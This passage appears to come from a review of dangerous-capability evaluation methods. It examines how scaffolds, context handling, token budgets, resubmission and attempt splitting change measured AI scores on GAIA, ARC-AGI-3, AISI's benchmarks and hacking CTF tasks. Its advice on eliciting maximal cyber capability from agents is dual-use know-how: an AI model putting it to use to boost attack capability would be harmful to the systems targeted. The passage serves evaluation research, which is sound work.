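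One scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. In Planner-Actor-Rater, a planner writes a short plan, an actor carries it out with tools, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back for more work. Starace modelled it loosely on Triframe, whose raters instead compare actions before the agent takes them. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without access to tools, then follows it in a fresh prompt that includes the plan.

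These are the scores on the harder questions, with technical errors counted as wrong answers. The last two columns give the difference, in percentage points, between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. The first of these columns includes the runs that a particular software fault stopped, and the second leaves them out.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap | Gap without faulty runs |
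|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the gaps ranged from 4 points for GPT-5.5 to 23 for Haiku, with errors counted as wrong.

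### A context rule that broke a tool

The software fault affected 314 runs, all with Anthropic's models in the two planning scaffolds. In these runs, compaction had removed earlier tool calls containing web addresses. When the agent then tried to open a page, Anthropic's system returned an error because the address was no longer in the context. Anthropic's software library couldn't read that error, so the run ended. Starace patched the library partway through, but some later runs still stopped on the underlying error.

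In METR's terms this is a spurious failure, and how an evaluator counts it changes the result. Opus scored 69.8% in Planner-Actor-Rater with the faulty runs counted as wrong and 83.7% with them left out. If all 43 faulty runs had succeeded, it would have scored 86.4%. So a repaired scaffold would have beaten ReAct by between 14 and 31 points. Starace's headline figure of 28 points leaves the faulty runs out. It may be a little too high, because compaction happens in long runs, which are often on harder questions.

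Starace estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping whole questions, which kept the three attempts at each question together. With errors counted as wrong, Opus scored 14.0 points higher in Planner-Actor-Rater than in ReAct (95% interval 6.2 to 22.1). Haiku also gained clearly, but the intervals for Gemini and GPT-5.5 included zero. The gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds can't be negative, so chance would produce some gap even if all three were equally good. This matters most for GPT-5.5, whose gaps are small.

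Some of the difference between ReAct and the other two scaffolds may also come from their tools, since Starace's ReAct agent used a web browser while the others had a search tool and a text editor. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, yet Gemini scored 11 points higher in planner-then-executor than in Planner-Actor-Rater, and Haiku scored 20 points lower. An evaluator who chose between these two by testing Gemini would have underestimated Haiku by 20 points.

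Longer runs don't explain the better scores. On the harder questions, agents averaged 22.0 tool calls in ReAct, 8.8 in Planner-Actor-Rater and 6.4 in planner-then-executor.

Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffold. With the faulty runs left out, Anthropic's models followed that pattern on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus had the largest gap of all. Stronger models therefore still need careful elicitation. The gaps may be a different size in normal use, though, because Starace switched off the models' reasoning modes to save money. A written plan may have supplied some of the thinking that a reasoning model would do anyway.

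### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The largest difference comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games that come without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher for using fewer actions. People can solve all the games. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, uses the semi-private games for its official scores.

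In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published the model's results in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide what to keep in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter uses the model developer's own context features. For Astra, it returns the model's earlier reasoning with each new request, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations.

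*When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) describes another difference between the harnesses. The Standard harness drops the oldest turns when the context is full, but it also invites the model to repeat in its replies anything it may need later. The Provider Adapter does not include this invitation. ARC Prize's testing policy rules out extra tools, such as code execution, unless ARC Prize declares them, so neither harness normally gives the model a file for notes.

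*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, calls context management a central challenge because each frame of a game is a grid of 64 by 64 cells. In July 2026, the official harness kept 175,000 characters of history, enough for about 42 frames at one character per cell, so old turns disappeared quickly.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. These are the scores on the semi-private games, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

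| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

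The two headline scores come from different rows. At the same effort, the gap is 36 points at the maximum setting and 80 at the low setting. ARC Prize runs each test only once, but the gap is at least 35 points in all six rows, which is too consistent to be chance.

The Provider Adapter also cost less in every row. On games that both harnesses solved at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens in total. So a larger budget doesn't explain why Astra did better with it.

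In the bottom row, the Provider Adapter still scored 61 points higher with reasoning switched off, when there should be little private reasoning for it to return. Much of the gain, at least at that setting, may therefore come from summarising old turns instead of dropping them. The Standard harness also scored higher with no reasoning than with low effort, possibly because a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thinking in its visible replies, which are the part that this harness keeps. ARC Prize didn't test either explanation.

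### Which of the changes helped

Before Astra came out, OpenAI had complained about the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which tested an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% in that harness. When OpenAI kept its reasoning and used compaction, Sol scored 38.3% with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, and it reported only the combined effect of the two changes.

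Lencevicius separated them for one of Google's models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four games. The Provider Adapter scored 63 points higher than the Standard harness, and two intermediate versions closed part of that gap:

| What the harness does | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Drops old turns, invites notes (Standard) | 0% |
| Summarises old turns | 43% |
| Summarises old turns, invites notes | 86% |
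| Summarises old turns, returns reasoning (Provider Adapter) | 100% |

Notes and returned reasoning seem to serve much the same purpose. Returning the reasoning added 36 points when the prompt didn't invite the model to take notes, but only about 9 when it did. An evaluator whose model provider doesn't offer returned reasoning could therefore recover most of the lost points with summaries and a sentence in the prompt inviting notes. The result is tentative, since it comes from one run of each version on each game, and it may not hold for Astra.

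### Which score is the model's capability

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the 99.9% as proof that the model has saturated the benchmark. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the site's own, compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness. That is still a very large improvement, but comparing 7.8% with 99.9% also credits the new model with gains that came from the harness.

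ARC Prize thinks the two harnesses measure different things and now publishes both scores. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions. Those conditions are also closer to the ones for the human testers, who had no scratch pad or code interpreter. ARC Prize believes that an artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with this harness, and it doesn't claim that Astra is one.

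The argument against relying on the common harness is that identical conditions can still favour some models. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with their earlier reasoning available, so removing it puts them in a situation they don't encounter in training or normal use. A model that writes more in its visible replies loses less. After OpenAI's July experiment, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted part of this argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them, but not a harness built for the benchmark. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers could create a parity problem, but finds that acceptable if the settings and costs are clear.

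For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the higher score is usually the relevant one. Any paying customer can use the features in the Provider Adapter, and they save money, so an attacker has good reason to use them. If these games measured a dangerous skill, an evaluator who reported 62.7% would have left an elicitation gap of about 37 points, even for an attacker without special expertise.

Chollet's objection to custom harnesses matters less here too, because an attacker can build a scaffold for one kind of target. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. If such a harness contains human knowledge about the games, the result shows what the model can do with that help, not what it can work out alone. The evaluator then has to judge whether an attacker could supply similar help for a real target.

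The Standard score is still useful for tracking progress across models, as long as the harness affects them about equally. Sol's jump on the public games suggests that it may not.

### Why METR saw no clear gain

METR lists differences in prompts, tools and sub-agents between its scaffolds and the commercial products, whereas ARC Prize's two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. The contrasting results could therefore mean that modern models perform well across different prompts and tools but badly when they lose memory. The GAIA results are evidence against the claim about prompts and tools, since one model's scores differed by 20 points between two scaffolds with the same tools.

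Task length may also matter. A scaffold can't lose information until the history outgrows the space available. In ARC-AGI-3, this happens after a few dozen frames. METR allowed millions of tokens per attempt, but an agent can use them across many calls with fairly short histories. METR doesn't report how many runs lost any context.

Lencevicius showed in a controlled test that the harm from forgetting depends on whether the agent can look up what it lost, not just on length. In each of 200 short artificial tasks, the agent saw a fact and needed it many steps later to choose one of ten options. It could look the fact up again in one version of the tasks but not in the other. With the full history, a low-cost OpenAI model called gpt-6-luna was right every time in both versions. When the scaffold kept only the most recent 24,000 tokens, the model was still right every time if it could look the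 fact up, but in only 15 of 200 tasks if it couldn't, which is close to guessing. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same pattern, with 200 correct answers when it could look the fact up and none when it couldn't. Inviting gpt-6-luna to take notes raised its success rate in the version without lookup only from 7.5% to 28.5%.

This may explain the contrast between METR and ARC Prize. A coding agent can reopen its files, but in ARC-AGI-3 the model's understanding of the rules exists only in its reasoning and notes. It can rediscover a lost rule by experimenting, but each experiment uses actions and lowers the score. An early harness from Duke University let a model search its full action history with Python code. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this setup solved all three available public games in about as many actions as people need.

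The explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it on METR's tasks. One test would be to run those tasks in ReAct with and without the model's earlier reasoning. Another would be to play the ARC-AGI-3 games in the Standard harness with a notes file. If the explanation is right, removing the reasoning should lower scores only slightly on tasks where the agent's progress is stored in files, and adding the notes file should close much of the gap between the harnesses.

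Claude Code and Codex may also have gained nothing because their makers designed them for users who check in on the work. The transcripts in which GPT-5 addressed an absent user support this. It could explain why extensive product development didn't lead to longer time horizons, but it doesn't apply to ARC-AGI-3, where neither harness involves a user. METR could test it by stating in the prompt that nobody will reply. The rerun with 32 million tokens makes a token shortage an unlikely explanation, at least for Opus 4.5.

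### What academic evaluations report

Readers can account for a scaffold only if the evaluator describes it, and few academic papers do. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers, most of them from 2023 to early 2026, that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They used a language model to extract details from the papers and checked samples of its output. The audit doesn't cover dangerous-capability evaluations as such, but policymakers may rely on papers like these when they judge what AI can do.

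The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. By this measure, the best model tested in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of the test. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap between tested and available models grew by about 4.07 points a year. In early 2026, the most common main model in these papers was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

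The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Most papers don't give test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the tests ran 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may come from more careful researchers, but the assumed dates could also be too late, which would exaggerate the gap for the other papers.

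Even so, about 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models they studied. Gringras and Salahshoor had also expected papers with negative findings to use more outdated models than those with positive findings, but found no sign of this. They didn't rerun any evaluations, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a newer model or a better setup.

They could obtain the full text of about a quarter of the papers. Of those that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Only 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools reported whether the model had access to any. Just 1.18% reported every setting that applied to their model, though the share rose from 0.60% in 2023 to 3.00% in early 2026.

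## Larger token budgets and repeated submissions in the UK institute's benchmark study

An evaluator who has chosen a scaffold still has to decide how many tokens the agent may use and how often it may submit an answer. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI studied both choices with a single scaffold, a version of the ReAct loop. They tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. The team also reused data from two cyber evaluations, but the main experiment covered these five benchmarks:

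| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Tasks | Token limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete jobs on a command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Change real software so that hidden tests pass | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solve very hard mathematics problems by writing code | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Answer medical queries, with no tools | 100 | 10 million |
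| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level questions, with no tools | 100 | 5 million |

Each model attempted every task ten times, five with oracle feedback and five without, for a total of almost 24,000 attempts. The scaffold compacted the context whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. The agent could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. After each submission, the scaffold prompted it to refine the answer or try something substantially different. With feedback, the scaffold also reported whether the answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct one. Without feedback, it reported only that the answer had been saved.

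A repetition guard ended stalled attempts. If an agent made three or more submissions in a row without using a tool, a small model checked whether they all meant the same thing, and the attempt stopped if they did.

### Reading a cumulative success curve

The study's main measurement is a curve that relates success to the number of tokens used. For attempt i, let κᵢ be the number of tokens the agent has used when it first submits a correct answer. The attempt then contributes

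Sᵢ(t) = 1 if κᵢ ≤ t, and Sᵢ(t) = 0 otherwise,

and the curve is the average over all N attempts,

S(t) = (S₁(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N.

HealthBench gives partial marks, so there each attempt contributes its highest score, from the moment the agent reaches it.

Suppose an agent makes five attempts, each with a limit of 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 0.4 million, 1.5 million and 6 million tokens, and two fail. The curve rises from zero to 20% at 0.4 million tokens, to 40% at 1.5 million and to 60% at 6 million. An evaluator with a budget of 1 million tokens would have reported 20%. If one of the failed attempts would have succeeded at 14 million, even 60% is too low. A curve that is still rising at the limit therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can do in that setup.

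The curve can never fall, because an attempt keeps its credit even if the agent later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Using the curve to estimate results at a limit of 1 million tokens also assumes that the first million tokens of a longer attempt look like a complete attempt under that limit. An agent that knew it had fewer tokens might work faster and do somewhat better than the curve shows.

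To decide whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measured its growth over the last doubling of the budget and converted it to a rate per tenfold increase:

g = (S(limit) − S(limit/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

They counted a curve as flat if g was below 1 percentage point, which means a rise of less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. On FrontierMath, with 12 problems and five attempts at each, a single late success adds 1.7 points, which is enough to make a curve count as rising. On Terminal-Bench, two late successes in 430 attempts would be enough. All six models' curves were still rising on Terminal-Bench by this measure, but some of the rises could be very small.

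### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at their own limits with scores at the budgets usual in published evaluations. Where the usual budgets covered a range, they measured the gain from its upper end. Gains are in percentage points, except on HealthBench, which has its own scale. The ± figures show the spread.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Average gain | With feedback | Without feedback |
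|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | +11.9 ± 10.4 | +15.5 ± 12.3 | +8.3 ± 7.5 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | +11.7 ± 11.0 | +11.9 ± 10.1 | +11.4 ± 12.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.9–7.3 million | +1.3 ± 1.0 | +1.2 ± 0.5 | +1.3 ± 1.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | +0.3 ± 0.3 | +0.3 ± 0.3 | +0.3 ± 0.4 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | +0.3 ± 0.4 | +0.5 ± 0.5 | +0.1 ± 0.2 |

The spreads for the first two benchmarks are almost as large as the gains, so an average gain of 12 points is a poor prediction for any one model. On FrontierMath, the average gain amounts to 1.4 extra problems.

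The rows also cover very different increases in budget. FrontierMath's budget grew tenfold, but Terminal-Bench's grew by only 37% from the top of its usual range. Converted to a rate per tenfold increase, the gains are 11.7 points for FrontierMath and about 9 for Terminal-Bench, 6 for Humanity's Last Exam, 1 for SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 for HealthBench. Terminal-Bench scores therefore rise with token budget nearly as fast as FrontierMath scores do, and the small gain on Terminal-Bench mostly reflects its small budget increase.

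This helps explain a much larger figure in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post about the same research. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks. That comparison starts near the bottom of the usual range, and most of the improvement comes before the budget reaches the top of that range. AISI doesn't specify whether 25% means percentage points or a relative increase. The models eventually solved about two thirds of the software tasks, so they would have started at roughly 41% in the first case and 53% in the second.

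The larger figure is probably the better guide to what many published Terminal-Bench scores leave out. The benchmark limits time, not tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues estimated the token equivalents from their own runs. The 7.3 million token figure corresponds to the longest time limit, 3.3 hours, whereas the median task allows 15 minutes.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that these time limits matter. Over half of the failed runs on a repaired version of Terminal-Bench had run out of time. At the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own simple scaffold. Most of that gap closed when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long. An evaluator who compared the two scaffolds only at the standard limits would have mistaken a difference in speed for a difference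 in capability.

Buchanan and colleagues also found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the version AISI used. AISI left out three tasks because of a scoring problem, so at least 25 faulty ones remained. On five tasks, agents succeeded at most 15% of the time before the repair and more than half the time afterwards, mainly because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. A larger budget doesn't help an agent pass a test that rejects correct work, so faults like these can make a curve level off too early.

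AISI thinks extra tokens help most where agents can check their own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. A result in *AutoDataBench* (2026) fits that explanation. Agents had to write tasks of suitable difficulty for another model, and they could measure a draft's difficulty only by running that model on it. Raising the time limit from 45 to 180 minutes increased one agent's score from 0.184 to 0.541 on the same 24 tasks, mostly because it had time to adjust the difficulty of its drafts.

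### Attempts that ended with tokens left

A flat curve could mean that agents used the extra budget without success, or that they stopped before using it. In the AISI experiment, they usually stopped early. Without feedback, the repetition guard ended every attempt on HealthBench, 98% on Humanity's Last Exam, 94% on FrontierMath and 92% on SWE-Bench Pro. Terminal-Bench was the only benchmark where a large share of attempts, about a third, used all their tokens.

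In the HealthBench row, the models ran out of new answers long before they ran out of tokens, so the row doesn't really compare 16,000 tokens of work with 10 million. Many of the attempts without feedback had already found the right answer, so stopping them lost nothing. But agents on SWE-Bench Pro also ran out of new answers when they knew they had failed. With feedback, 31.3% of attempts ended without a correct solution, and the guard had stopped nearly all of them.

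METR would count stopping this early as a spurious failure, but the scaffold already invited the agent to try a different approach after every wrong answer. In the search experiments by Xia and colleagues, such encouragement had almost no effect, while changing the context rule did affect the results. A different context rule might therefore raise the SWE-Bench Pro curve too, so the flat end of the curve is weak evidence that the models had reached their limit. McFadyen and colleagues express a similar reservation and treat weak gains as a property of their protocol.

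### What repeated submissions added

To measure how much resubmitting helped, McFadyen and colleagues compared the share of attempts in which the first answer was correct with the share in which any answer was correct. For HealthBench, they counted an answer as correct if it scored above 0.38, the median.

| Benchmark | Average gain | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
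| FrontierMath | +6.4 | +5.3 | +7.5 |
| Terminal-Bench | +10.4 | +8.4 | +12.4 |
| HealthBench | +14.2 | +12.7 | +15.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +14.4 | +12.7 | +16.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +17.3 | +9.3 | +25.2 |

Agents made 90% of the gain from resubmission within three or four submissions on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but needed 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. Because a few short answers use few tokens, HealthBench scores can improve a lot with resubmission and hardly at all with a larger token budget.

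Oracle feedback had by far its largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. The models' first answers were right about 24% of the time. They eventually found the right answer in 49.5% of attempts with feedback and about 33% without. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, so agents couldn't work through the options. Successful attempts took slightly more submissions with feedback than without. Feedback seems to have helped because a model kept looking when told its answer was wrong. It also significantly improved results on SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks.

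The higher figure applies only to an actor who can check answers during the attempt. McFadyen and colleagues consider such checking most realistic when the feedback comes from outside the model, for example when an agent runs code.

Even without feedback, the study's scoring is generous because any correct submission earns credit. If the correct answer is 15 and the agent submits 12, then 15, then 18, the attempt counts as solved, but a person who relied on the last answer would be wrong. Counting only first submissions would remove the whole gain in the table's no-feedback column, up to 12.7 points. McFadyen and colleagues report in a footnote that scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. Scores fell most on HealthBench, because models often found a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models generally kept a correct solution once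 they had one, so scoring the last submission did not lower the results. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best submission recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

The curves without feedback estimate how often a model produces a correct answer at some point, which is the relevant measure for an attacker who can easily test every answer. An attacker who has to choose an answer without testing needs to know how often the model's final answer is correct.

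### One long attempt or several short ones

The same number of tokens can pay for one long attempt or several short ones. Evaluators often report the second option as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With three successes in ten attempts, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%.

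For a fair comparison, the total budget has to stay the same. If the total is B tokens, each of the k attempts gets B/k, and a success counts only if it comes within that share. In an invented example, an agent makes ten attempts at each of two tasks. On task A, three attempts succeed, after 0.6, 4 and 7 million tokens. On task B, nine succeed, each after 2 to 3 million. With 10 million tokens in total, the results are:

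| How the agent spends 10 million tokens | Task A | Task B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt of 10 million | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Two attempts of 5 million | 38% | 100% | 69% |
| Ten attempts of 1 million | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Short attempts are better for task A, which the agent occasionally solves quickly. They never leave enough time for task B.

These are the study's actual results at each benchmark's token limit, averaged over the six models. The last column gives the total budget above which ten short attempts did better than one long one.

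| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Short attempts better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

Splitting the budget helped most on the two benchmarks without tools, where a model has no files or programs to build up during an attempt. It generally helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

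The two largest gains are probably overestimated. McFadyen and colleagues pooled attempts with and without feedback, reasoning that the first submission comes before any feedback, but they also counted later submissions. If a model solved a question in all five attempts with feedback and in none of the five without, it would score 50% for one long attempt and 100% for ten short ones, even if extra attempts did not help without feedback. This could account for part of the 19-point difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where feedback mattered most.

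On HealthBench, the scores given by the grader, GPT-4o-mini, differed from the consensus of two stronger models by about 0.24 (one standard deviation). These errors can inflate the result when the best of ten scores counts. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they are as often too low as too high, but that applies only to an average. An answer that deserves 0.30 would have roughly a 37% chance of passing the 0.38 threshold by luck. If the errors were independent, there would be about a 99% chance that at least one of ten such answers passes. The errors actually cluster on particular questions, which makes the effect smaller. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem, since the same grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in a check.

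Two other experiments suggest that neither sampling several independent answers nor having one agent revise its work is a safe default. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard programming tasks. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, picking the best of several independent answers solved 80% of the tasks, while a single agent that revised its work using feedback solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, picking the best answer solved 78%, and the revising agent solved 93%.

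In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave agents far larger budgets, up to 100 million tokens, on tasks that have no perfect solution, such as packing shapes tightly. They compared letting an agent keep working with repeatedly starting again and keeping the best result. If all attempts are equally good on average, the best of n attempts beats the best of m with probability n/(n + m), so ten fresh starts beat one about 91% of the time. Agents that kept working at first improved faster than fresh starts would, because they could build on earlier work. After the first few compactions, they improved no faster and often more slowly.

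On one packing task, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens did better than one long session or ten short ones. Under the rating system that Liu and colleagues used, the three sessions would win about 82% of comparisons with the single session and 89% with the ten. The researchers present this as a successful prediction from the point at which a single session falls behind fresh starts, which they put at 38 million tokens. But their rule divides the budget by that figure and rounds down, which gives two sessions, not three. The mismatch doesn't change the measured advantage of three sessions, and on MLS-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, the split chosen by the rule also beat one long session and ten short ones. The researchers suggest that agents commit to an approach early and find it harder to abandon as it fills the context.

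An attacker can choose whichever split works best, so an evaluator who wants to find the upper limit should try at least one intermediate split as well as the two extremes.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

Two models can have the same score for different reasons. Suppose one model always solves the same four tasks out of ten and never solves the other six, while another solves each of eight tasks in half of its attempts and never solves the other two. Both score 40%, but an attacker who can retry would get much more from the second.

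McFadyen and colleagues therefore divided the progress from one model generation to the next into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent attempts. Reliability is how often the model succeeds on tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to solve them.

Reach grew on all five benchmarks. For a task of average difficulty, the estimated increase from the oldest model to the newest was 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 25 on Terminal-Bench, 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, 10 on HealthBench and 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on three benchmarks. The newest models needed about half as many output tokens on HealthBench, a third fewer on Terminal-Bench and a fifth fewer on SWE-Bench Pro. These reductions remained when the researchers looked only at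 tasks that every model could solve. Efficiency showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

A small token budget can hide newer models' ability to solve more tasks, because the tasks that only they can solve tend to be harder and may need more tokens. AISI's blog post also claims that newer models gain more from additional tokens. The study's results support this for FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench. On the other three benchmarks, a model's release date had little relation to how steeply its performance rose with more tokens once it had begun to solve tasks. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), similarly finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend.

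### The missing test of compaction

Every attempt in the main experiment and the appendix used compaction, which made long attempts possible. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a larger token budget from the effect of compaction.

A rough calculation suggests that compaction mattered more on SWE-Bench Pro than on Terminal-Bench. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens per turn and keeps its full history fills a 200,000-token window after using about 10 million tokens in total. It could almost finish a Terminal-Bench attempt without compaction, but would need compaction to use the 30 million tokens allowed on SWE-Bench Pro. Agents that read longer files would need it much sooner.

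The summaries could also have lowered scores. If a summary left out an answer that the agent had already tried, the agent might submit it again, and enough repetition would end the attempt. To test this, AISI could rerun a sample of tasks under a second context rule, or compare models with larger windows with and without summaries. Testing a second scaffold would also help, since all the results come from one. McFadyen and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound on what simple methods can achieve. That is reasonable for an actor who can check answers, but the generous scoring tends to overstate what an actor without such a check could achieve.

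### Reporting results and comparing generations

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report performance over a range of budgets and document the number of submissions, the feedback and the split between long and short attempts. These choices should match the actor or deployment the evaluation is about. Few developers and benchmark maintainers publish these details. Of the 61 sources the team reviewed, 69% gave no token budget, 77% gave no time limit and 46% didn't state how many submissions they allowed.

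To compare generations of models, the UK institute's study recommends testing every model with the same protocol and the same wide range of token budgets. Suppose an old model scores 40% with either 1 million or 10 million tokens, while a new one scores 42% with 1 million and 60% with 10 million. The new model's lead is 2 points at the smaller budget and 20 at the larger. If a third model scored 30% with 1 million tokens and 45% with 10 million, testing it at the smaller budget and the new model at the larger would suggest 30 points of progress, when the real difference is 12 points at the smaller budget and 15 at the larger.

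The same token budget can cost more with one model than with another because developers charge different prices per token. An evaluator who wants to know what a criminal group could afford should also compare models at equal cost.

Large budgets are expensive, so evaluators also need a rule for when to stop. AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget, the point at which more tokens stop extending what a model can do. Another option is to use the budget with the lowest cost per solved task. On difficult cyber tasks, AISI found that this cost first falls as the budget grows, then rises as more tokens go into attempts that have already failed. Stopping at the lowest point is cost-effective, but it could miss the successes that matter most, since an attacker with one valuable target may be willing to pay far more than the average cost.

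## Cyber evaluations: how the token limit changes the estimated capability

Restrictive setups led cybersecurity evaluators to underestimate models well before token budgets reached the millions. InterCode-CTF, a 2023 benchmark, has 100 capture-the-flag tasks from a practice site for high-school students. In each task, an agent has to find a hidden piece of text in a computer system. The benchmark's designers reported a score of 40%, and later teams reported 29%, 72% and 95%, all within about 14 months. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported the 95% score and collected the earlier figures.

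These percentages aren't strictly comparable. Google DeepMind's 29% covers 81 of the tasks and the 95% covers 85, because both teams left out tasks that no longer worked in their setups. If all 15 tasks that Turtayev and colleagues excluded counted as failures, their score would be 81%, which is still above 72%. The models also differ, since the 40% came from GPT-4 and the 29% from Google's Gemini 1.0.

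### What changed between 30% and 95%

Turtayev and colleagues also tested the same model, GPT-4o, in the original and new designs, which gives a better idea of where the gains came from. In the original design, the agent could take up to ten actions and saw only its last five commands and their outputs, with each output cut to 500 characters.

| Agent | Tasks solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original design, one attempt | 26 |
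| GPT-4o, original design, ten attempts | 43 |
| GPT-4o, new design, five attempts | 79 |
| The same, with o1-preview writing the plan | 81 |

The new design let the agent see its full history, with outputs of up to 3,500 characters, and gave it 30 turns. The agent wrote a thought before each action and made a plan partway through. The team also installed tools that the model had tried to use, and turned on a feature that keeps its commands in a valid format.

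A newer model therefore accounts for only two of the 55 extra tasks. Repeated attempts account for 17, and changes to the agent account for the other 36. When the team undid some of these changes one at a time, removing the formatting feature caused the largest loss, eight tasks. The team didn't restore the five-command history on its own, so the effect of that context rule is unknown.

In the original design, GPT-4o solved fewer tasks than the older GPT-4, which solved 40 in one attempt. An evaluator using only that design would have concluded that the newer model was worse at hacking.

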